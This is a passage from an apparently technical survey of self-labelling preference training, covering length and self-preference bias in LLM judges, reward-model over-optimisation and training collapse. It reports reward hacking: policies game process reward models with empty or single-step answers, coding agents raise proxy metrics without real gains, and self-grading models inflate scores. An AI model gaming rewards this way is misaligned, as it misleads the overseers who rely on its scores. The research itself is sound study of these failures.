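| Llama-3, prompted self-judge | −2.70 | +1.01 | +0.62 | +2.92 |

With the implicit reward, the difference grew in every round for both models, although DICE refits the penalty each round. Judging by the runs with known lengths, Zephyr's answers would have grown from 1,848 characters in round one to roughly 1,950 in round two and 2,350 in round three. If the estimate is right, answers kept getting longer in round three while the length-controlled win rate fell, which would be consistent with bias amplification. But the estimate is indirect, and without a run using a frozen judge, it can't show that the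 judge's own preference grew.

For the prompted self-judge, the best length penalty in the search was zero, so its labels did not favour longer answers on average. The win rates suggest that the answers still got longer. Answers also grew much longer in Yuan and colleagues' loop, but not in the Meta-led team's, which favoured shorter answers when scores were close.

Answers also get longer when the judge is a fixed external model. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on pairs ranked by the reward model PairRM. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when PairRM ranked UltraFeedback's existing answers, and 2,198 when it ranked answers Mistral had written itself. Since the judge was the same, the difference came from the source of the answers. Length grew further with more rounds of training.

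Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss is partly responsible. A policy's answers to the same prompt are much more alike than answers from different models, so a judge struggles to rank them, and DPO pushes apart two answers that barely differ. They modify the loss to require a wider gap between the two answers when the reference model already assigns the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and a narrower gap when it doesn't. Because longer answers usually have lower probability, this tends to give more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. In their tests, the new loss gave better results than DPO at the same answer length.

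Iterative training can make responses longer with or without self-labelling, but the evidence doesn't yet show that self-labelling lengthens them faster than an equally biased outside judge would.

### Biases that nobody has named

DICE's length penalty works only because its designers already knew that length was a problem and could easily measure it. They could not have learned of the problem from the implicit reward. A similar penalty for flattery would require measuring how much of an answer's agreement with the user is unwarranted, and that requires knowing when the user is wrong.

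Even for length, aiming for an average difference of zero is a rough solution. Some questions need long answers, and an average of zero could hide a preference for answers that are too long on some prompts and too short on others.

In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) tried to weaken spurious features without identifying them. They trained a policy on all the UltraFeedback pairs, then kept the 70% with the largest implicit reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A large margin means that the policy strongly agrees with the outside label. They expect this filtering to help because neural networks usually learn clear patterns first and memorise noise and minor features later.

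One experiment compared four ways of selecting data for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. When the data was selected by margin, the policy's implicit rewards correlated least with answer length and most with GPT-4's quality scores. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores did not weaken the link with length, perhaps because GPT-4 also has a length bias. If an implicit reward simply reinforced its own preferences, selecting by margin should have strengthened the link with length, but on this one small model the link weakened.

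This use of the implicit reward is milder than self-labelling because it can discard a pair but not reverse an outside label. The full method also adds pairs that the policy writes and labels itself. Performance improved as the number of these pairs grew to twice the size of the original dataset, then dropped slightly at three times. Ko and colleagues say the drop may reflect the model's biases and less varied answers.

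To limit such biases, one method scores answers with a weighted average of the latest implicit reward (70%) and the previous round's (30%). This can reduce errors that differ between rounds, but it can't remove a preference that persists across them. In the idealised version of DICE, the two rewards are identical, so averaging them has no effect.

### Do models favour their own text?

A model may also prefer text because it wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed this ability, self-preference rose and fell with it. This suggests that recognition causes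 the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that it isn't proof.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a different cause, which is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this bias would look like self-preference. They used conversations in which people had compared answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. For the open models they could examine, Wataoka and colleagues also calculated how predictable each answer was to the judge. Most of these judges favoured predictable text more than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written it.

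A model that prefers its own answers may be right. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the scores a model gives its own answers and subtracts scores from separate reference judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where the correct answer is known. They looked at problems that only one of two models had solved. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own in 86% of cases.

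The 86% figure may overstate the bias, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge other models' attempts. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For questions the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge favoured that answer. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted this rate.

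The remainder varies between models. On mathematics problems it had got wrong, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more likely to accept another model's wrong answer than its own. Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to accept its own, although this result comes from only 20 problems. Several larger Qwen and Llama models still clearly preferred their own wrong answers on factual questions.

Newer models show the effect as well. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. This needn't be favouritism, because GPT-5 probably avoids bugs it can easily detect, so those left in its code are likely to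 be ones it also misses as a judge.

Telling the judge who wrote an answer can also create a bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told whose output they were scoring. Judges raised the scores of outputs labelled "self" and lowered those of outputs labelled "other", even when the labels were false.

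These studies measured verdicts and did not train models on them. In a self-labelling loop, the policy usually writes both answers in a new pair, so a uniform bonus for its own text cancels out. A preference for familiar text does not cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of it than others. Suppose a prompted self-judge scores an answer by its quality $q$ plus a small bonus $\lambda \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ for familiarity. With a moving training reference, one exact round gives

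$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 1.1 in each round. For two equally good answers, the log-odds in favour of the more typical one grow by 10% after one round, 33% after three and 61% after five. The growth compounds even though the bonus has the same strength throughout, because familiarity is measured under the current policy, which earlier rounds have already shifted towards the typical answer. This calculation doesn't apply to the implicit reward, which measures changes in probability.

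Roytburg and colleagues' control separates self-bias from poor judging in general. That distinction also matters less for training, because both produce wrong labels on questions the policy gets wrong. A judge that misses only its own model's mistakes would be especially harmful in a training loop, since those are the mistakes it needs to catch.

### Fixed judges are biased too

Outside judges have many of the same faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five explicit reward models, four close to the state of the art and one older. Each model was given a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480 words). The older model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer ones did worse, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual length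 bias.

The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. All five scored the same wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model sided with the user 24% of the time and the worst 63%.

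They also found that rewards depended on whose style an answer resembled. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others. This relative probability had an average correlation with reward of only about 0.1, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model may therefore favour one language model's style over another's for reasons unrelated to quality.

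Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues computed the difference between a reward model's average hidden representations of padded and concise answers, then removed that direction before the model computed its reward. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced the penalty on hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.10 to 0.04.

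The method didn't work for sycophancy because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Model style was also too entangled with content for such a simple fix. The method still requires someone to identify the bias and build examples of it, as DICE's penalty does.

A fixed judge can pass serious biases on to a policy, and repeated training can strengthen them. The policy can also learn to exploit the judge's flaws.

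But a fixed judge's preferences don't shift towards longer or more familiar answers when the policy starts writing them. If the judge favours familiar text, it measures familiarity by its own unchanging probabilities, so in the idealised case each round adds the same amount to the log-odds, whereas a self-judge would add more each time. Combining judges also helps if their biases differ. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

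A fixed judge is also easier to check. Developers can measure its biases once, on answers chosen for the purpose, and reuse the same correction as long as the policy's answers stay similar to those tested. With a self-labelling loop, they have to measure again after every round, and DICE does so only for length.

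## When does self-labelling turn into reward hacking?

Reward hacking can also occur without self-labelling, when a policy exploits the flaws of a fixed external judge. Since 2022, researchers have measured how this happens, and their results are the natural baseline for loops in which the judge changes along with the policy.

### Over-optimising a fixed judge

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the scores it gives, but quality by human standards improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward.

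Researchers need to measure the true quality of a model's answers at many points during training to find where it starts to decline, but asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

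The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Simply drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gave a similar curve, $d\,(a - b\,d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this second formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

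Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. It falls back to its starting level at $d = e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given distance.

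Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing answers that score $s$ above average then raises expected quality by

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Noise reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from the policy moving towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

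DPO-trained policies show the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When the penalty on this movement was weak, the best results came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's hardly fell when it was trained with IPO.

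These results concern DPO's implicit reward directly, but the models learned from a fixed dataset and did not label any data themselves. Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward's accuracy could reveal the problem. Among models of the same size, its accuracy at ranking answers had no clear relationship with the quality of the policy's own answers.

They trace part of the problem to finite datasets, which leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one label prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and a third answer, C, never appears in the data. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B, so it can be equally low whether the policy divides its probability between A and B or gives almost all of it to C. An explicit reward model could also overrate C, but the policy would have to sample C before training could reinforce the error.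 In DPO, the policy itself defines the reward, so overrating C means giving it too much probability.

A modest amount of training against a fixed judge can be safe. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using an outside reward model to pick better answers. The final model beat one trained by ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons. They saw no sign of reward hacking, but two rounds may have been too few to reach the point where answer quality peaks and begins to fall.

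More capable systems still exploit fixed measures. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, tested coding agents that repeatedly revise a program to improve an easy-to-compute measure of performance. In 73.8% of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not.

### Retraining the judge between rounds

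If the trouble comes from answers the judge has never seen, an obvious remedy is to collect labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as high and comes at $k$ times the distance. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

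Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters again replaced human labellers. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the labels.

With the first proxy, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive at that distance when the proxies were retrained and the policy restarted from the original model each round. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the old and new proxies saved training time but worked no better than using only the newest one. Combining proxies was more useful when the proxies were larger.

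The gains became small after about three rounds, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation. The formula predicted steadier gains, but it assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, whereas the best variant in the experiment started over each round.

Continuing from the latest policy was much less reliable than restarting each round, which produced steady improvement with the same method of combining labels. The continued policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety during prolonged training, which left the policy little room to improve. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average, but it didn't rescue the runs that had over-optimised most severely.

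DICE and most other self-labelling loops also start each round of training from the latest policy. Their judge changes every round too, but it doesn't get the fresh outside labels that made retraining useful for Wolf and colleagues.

### When the judge and the policy share weights

To exploit a fixed judge, a policy has to find answers that the judge overrates. Making one of those answers more likely doesn't change the score the judge gives it. With an implicit reward it does. If an update takes the policy from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$ while the reference model stays the same, the reward of an answer changes by

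$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - \hat r_{\text{old}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling an answer's probability adds 0.07 to its reward, whether the answer is good or bad. Any accidental increase in an answer's probability therefore creates a flaw in the judge, so the policy doesn't have to search for one.

In iterative DPO, self-labelling turns into reward hacking only between rounds, because the pipeline labels all the answers before training on them. Within a round, the labels are as fixed as those of an outside judge. But the pipeline labels the next batch with a reward that includes any changes from the last round.

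A theorem in the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues helps show when the next round will reinforce such a change. If we ignore how training on one answer affects others, a small DPO step makes an answer more likely when it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's current implicit reward predicts. The theorem assumes that labels follow true preferences, but the same calculation works for labels from any source.

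With soft labels and fixed references, the predictions already match the labels, so nothing changed in that version of the exact solution. Hard labels create a mismatch because they record even a near-tie as a certain win. Updating the training reference also creates one, because the prediction for every pair then starts at 50%, so any answer that the labels favour gains probability. Both effects occur regardless of the answers' true quality. Shared weights therefore don't guarantee a runaway loop, but most pipelines make choices that allow one.

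### Why the training reward stops being a warning sign

Gao and colleagues detected reward hacking from the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Developers without a gold model can at least compare a fixed judge's scores with occasional human ratings of the same answers. The implicit reward is less informative because its average over the policy's own answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This average measures only how far the policy has moved, and it is positive after any change, including a harmful one.

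In the made-up example with a good answer, a padded one and a wrong one, the average implicit reward is 0.004 after ordinary DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the original model as the reference. It then climbs to 0.012, 0.020, 0.027, 0.034 and 0.040 over five self-labelled rounds. Mean quality peaks in the first of those rounds, but the reward keeps rising by a similar amount each round, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

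This also complicates the definition of reward hacking. If any movement away from the reference raises the average reward, every decline in quality counts as hacking, whatever caused it. The third-round losses in DICE would count, for example, even though repeated prompts or an overly large step could also have caused them. Plotting the implicit reward against quality wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

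Shared weights also affect which mistakes the judge can catch. As with the generation-verification gap, picking high-scoring answers helps only if reward correlates with quality among the answers the policy gives. A judge that shares the policy's systematic errors is less likely to meet this condition, because it gives the policy's typical mistakes the same reward as correct answers. GPT-5 often did this with its own failing code in tests by Pombal and colleagues. If the reward doesn't reflect any of the remaining differences in quality, selection has no benefit, and even a slight preference for a flaw such as padding then makes it harmful.

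A policy and a separately trained reward model can also share misconceptions, especially if they started from the same base model. Self-labelling differs only in how much the misconceptions overlap, which has to be measured for each pair of policy and reward model.

### A model that edits and grades its own work

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model as author and judge, without training it further. GPT-3.5 graded college application essays and suggested improvements, then revised each essay five times using this feedback. Three people with a background in the humanities graded each version using the same criteria.

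GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the scores people gave them. By the last revision, the human scores were falling while the model's were not. The model and the human raters agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On style, detail and the development of ideas, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or later fell. GPT-4 also inflated its scores for its own revisions, but the human scores for them rose towards the end.

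As a control, Pan and colleagues had another copy of the same model grade each essay without seeing the earlier revisions and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge could see different numbers of earlier revisions. Sharing weights therefore wasn't enough to inflate the scores unless the author and judge also shared a conversation history.

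This experiment is an analogy for self-labelling, and it is reassuring in one respect. A prompted self-judge in a training loop is usually given a single answer without the history behind it, like the copy whose scores remained accurate. But the essays were revised to score well with the judge that had the history, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded the policy for high scores from the other copy. With an implicit reward, there is no conversation to share or withhold, and the reward is connected to the policy only through the weights.

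### Training on rewards from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers provides stronger evidence about training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) compared three rewards on Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. The first rewarded correct final answers. The second, self-certainty, rewarded the model for being confident in what it wrote. The third rewarded agreement with the most common answer among the model's own attempts.

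Rewarding self-certainty eventually lowered performance in every setting tested. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with extra mathematical training, and those models improved on both mathematics and science problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first when trained with majority voting on science problems, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps as the policy converged on a single answer.

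The mathematics-specialised models were probably right more often to begin with, which would make their majority votes more reliable. A model can raise its self-certainty just by becoming more confident in whatever it already writes, because self-certainty doesn't require separate attempts to agree.

Rahman and colleagues also trained models on answer keys in which they had replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the key was wrong. Llama's results got worse once half of the key was wrong. The errors came from the model itself, as they do in self-labelling, but the key didn't change during training and still contained many correct answers. Either difference could explain why the Qwen models kept their gains, and no run tested them separately.

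How vulnerable a model is to these rewards also depends on its earlier training. Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority voting after Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with detailed reasoning that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't have this effect. Further pretraining on mathematical text made the gains larger, but couldn't replace fine-tuning on the detailed reasoning.

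One suggestion is to watch for a training reward that has levelled off while performance on other tests stays flat. This can be a sign that more training is unlikely to help, but checking for it requires tests with known answers, which are information from outside the model's own reward.

These experiments are also only an analogy for DPO's implicit reward, which measures changes in probability instead of confidence. Rahman and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and their tasks had correct answers, unlike most requests to chatbots. But in both cases the policy can raise its reward by changing its own probabilities, which makes shared-weight hacking possible.

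### A judge without labels can still be separate

A judge can lack outside labels and still stay fixed while the policy changes. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues tested such a judge in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026). It was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. Training one usually requires people to mark the steps as right or wrong, or at least a key of final answers, but Gadetsky and colleagues trained theirs without either.

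The researchers placed a plus or minus sign after each step of mathematical solutions and measured the probability that the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to those signs. Each prompt contained several solutions, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. The researchers then trained a judge built on the same model to place the first error in each solution at the position that gave the signs the highest probability.

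The reward used to train the judge was computed from the model's own probabilities, and it could also be hacked. When every solution in a prompt received the same verdict, such as "no errors", the probability could become misleadingly high because the model was continuing a pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a penalty for batches dominated by a single verdict.

After training the judge, the researchers froze it and used it to train separate policies by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another judge on the same solutions with the correctness labels included. Each run lasted up to 532 updates.

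| Policy | Judge trained with labels | Judge trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 updates | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred updates | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking after about 30 updates | Hacking after about 100 updates |

The policies also hacked the two judges in different ways. With the judge trained on labels, they learned to give empty or nearly empty answers, which it scored at about 0.65. With the other judge, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct step and stopped. When asked to solve an equation, for instance, it wrote that it would clear the denominators, repeated the equation and received a score of 0.98.

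Greater accuracy doesn't explain why the label-free judge lasted longer. When the two judges picked the best of eight solutions, the label-free judge's choice was correct 60.1% of the time and the other judge's 60.0%. Judges with similar accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore respond very differently to a policy trained to raise their scores, much as the accuracy of the implicit reward failed to predict policy quality in the DPO experiments.

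Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third judge with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the label-free judge. Policies trained against it no longer gave empty answers, but they still exploited the scoring by putting the whole solution into one long step. The type of hacking thus seemed to depend more on the labels than on the judge's training method.

This frozen judge, trained without human labels, held up better than one trained with them, so a lack of human labels isn't enough to explain why self-certainty and majority voting failed. But the judge was separate from the policies and, at 14 billion parameters, larger than any of them, so its success doesn't show that a policy can safely judge itself.

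## When does self-labelling make training collapse?

Researchers use "collapse" for at least four different events. The two answers in each preference pair can become so alike that training stops improving the policy. The policy can settle on a single answer to each prompt, or even on the same answer to every prompt. DPO can make both the chosen and rejected answers less likely and shift their probability to unintended text. Finally, models that learn from generated text can lose the rare parts of the original data. All four can happen in a self-labelling loop, but some come from how a pipeline samples answers or from the DPO loss, and using an outside judge to label the data doesn't prevent those.

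### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

Because the current policy usually writes both answers in a new pair, the rejected answers improve along with the policy and may catch up with the chosen ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this gradually removes the learning signal. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

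$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ always lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most $C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. If the representations converge and $C$ stays bounded, the gradient approaches zero.

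In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to judge its own answers over four rounds of training. The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's representations of the two became more similar.

The policy itself did not collapse. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 19.9% over the four rounds. The same loop raised Llama-3.1-70B's win rate from 20.0% to 35.6%, in twice as many self-labelled rounds as Yuan and colleagues ran on a model of that size. A vanishing gradient would explain a plateau better than a decline, because a policy that receives no updates doesn't change. The Adam optimiser also rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller gradients need not mean smaller steps. The greater danger may be that hard labels record a guess between two nearly equal answers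 as a certain win.

Wang and colleagues keep the two answers in each pair distinct by using answers from other versions of the model. The initial model answers each prompt alongside the current one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, whose best answer replaces the chosen one if the current model scores it higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Two such rounds take about as much compute as four ordinary ones. Most of the benefit came from including the initial model's answers as candidates for rejection, which alone raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%.

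They also ran both loops with AutoJ, a separate judge model that comes in two sizes. These are length-controlled win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Judge | Ordinary loop, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Temporal loop, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | 20.48 | 27.94 |
| AutoJ-6B | 16.28 | 18.15 | 19.64 | 20.95 | 22.67 | 22.30 |
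| AutoJ-13B | 14.59 | 19.42 | 21.43 | 19.59 | 26.61 | 19.87 |

After four ordinary rounds, the results were nearly the same with all three judges. The temporal loop started higher with every judge, but with AutoJ-13B it lost its advantage in the second round. The raw win rate in that round was 35.4%, so the answers had probably become much longer.

A fixed external judge can't stop the two answers from becoming alike as long as the policy writes both. The temporal loop's remedy uses the initial model, which is an earlier version of the policy, so it adds no outside information.

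### When the policy settles on one answer

A majority-vote reward strengthens whichever answer the policy already gives most often. Suppose the policy gives one answer to a problem 60% of the time and another 40%. In a vote among three attempts, the more common answer wins about 65% of the time, so training tends to make it more likely. Once its probability reaches 80%, it wins about 90% of the votes. Repeated training therefore locks in the answer that was most common at the start, as He and colleagues proved.

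He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with the correct answers. At first the two runs did about equally well on competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the votes became less accurate and the benchmark scores fell. They tried five rewards based on the model's own outputs and tuned the training settings for each, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Their most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps.

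The symptoms of collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, which sharpening tends to produce. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

The starting model mattered too. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps. But for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, majority voting still rewarded mostly correct answers at the end of training.

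Training on more problems made collapse more likely. He et al. trained for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model even improved on other benchmarks after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong.

A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain why the number of problems matters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems affect one another through the parameters they share. In Ding's mathematical model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for short answers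 or for a particular number. With a vote among three attempts, the log-odds change on average by

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \overline{F}, \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of plus, $\eta$ is the step size and $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. Each problem gets only a $1/N$ share of the training, but every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

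Suppose the policy gives its preferred answer 60% of the time on every problem, with half the problems leaning towards plus and half towards minus. Their effects on $v$ cancel. Random sampling then shifts $v$ slightly towards plus, so that the problems leaning towards plus rise to 65% and the others fall to 55%. The size of $F$ is 0.068 at 65% and 0.025 at 55%, so the next update moves $v$ further towards plus. A shared shift stops growing once problems reach about 79%, where $F$ is largest, and shrinks above that level.

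Whether training collapses depends on which process is faster. Separate training on each problem eventually takes it past 79%, but the time this needs grows in proportion to $N$. Meanwhile the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With more problems, the shift has longer to grow, and the critical number is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, $F_0$ is the starting value of $F$ and $F^*$ is its maximum, about 0.096. Halving $\lambda$ therefore allows about four times as many problems.

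In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, half the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. In collapsed runs, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Models that started well above 79% confidence never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. The threshold is close to the one He and colleagues found, but this means little, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

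Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any constant preference for one answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. In an ordinary version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

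These experiments are good evidence that a shared preference causes this kind of collapse, at least in a small network. Ding did not test any pretrained language models. The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should have been almost immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

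Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often overall. With a large enough bonus, it no longer gave the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned an arbitrary rule that divided the answers evenly.

A fixed judge with the correct answers would remove the feedback behind this collapse. In Ding's model, the average update would become $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct answer. If a shared shift moved some problems from 60% to 65% and others to 55%, their updates would be 0.228 and 0.248 respectively. The problems that fell to 55% would improve faster, so the shift would shrink. This holds as long as the policy is right more than half the time. A fixed judge that preferred the same type of answer on every problem could still push the policy towards that type.

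A fixed judge does not preserve variety either, although He and colleagues found that training on correct answers reduced the policy's uncertainty more slowly than majority voting did.

Both studies used reinforcement learning with votes, so they don't show how many prompts would destabilise a loop that uses DPO's implicit reward.

### When DPO moves probability to unintended answers

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are paraphrases of the chosen one, but they can also have the opposite meaning.

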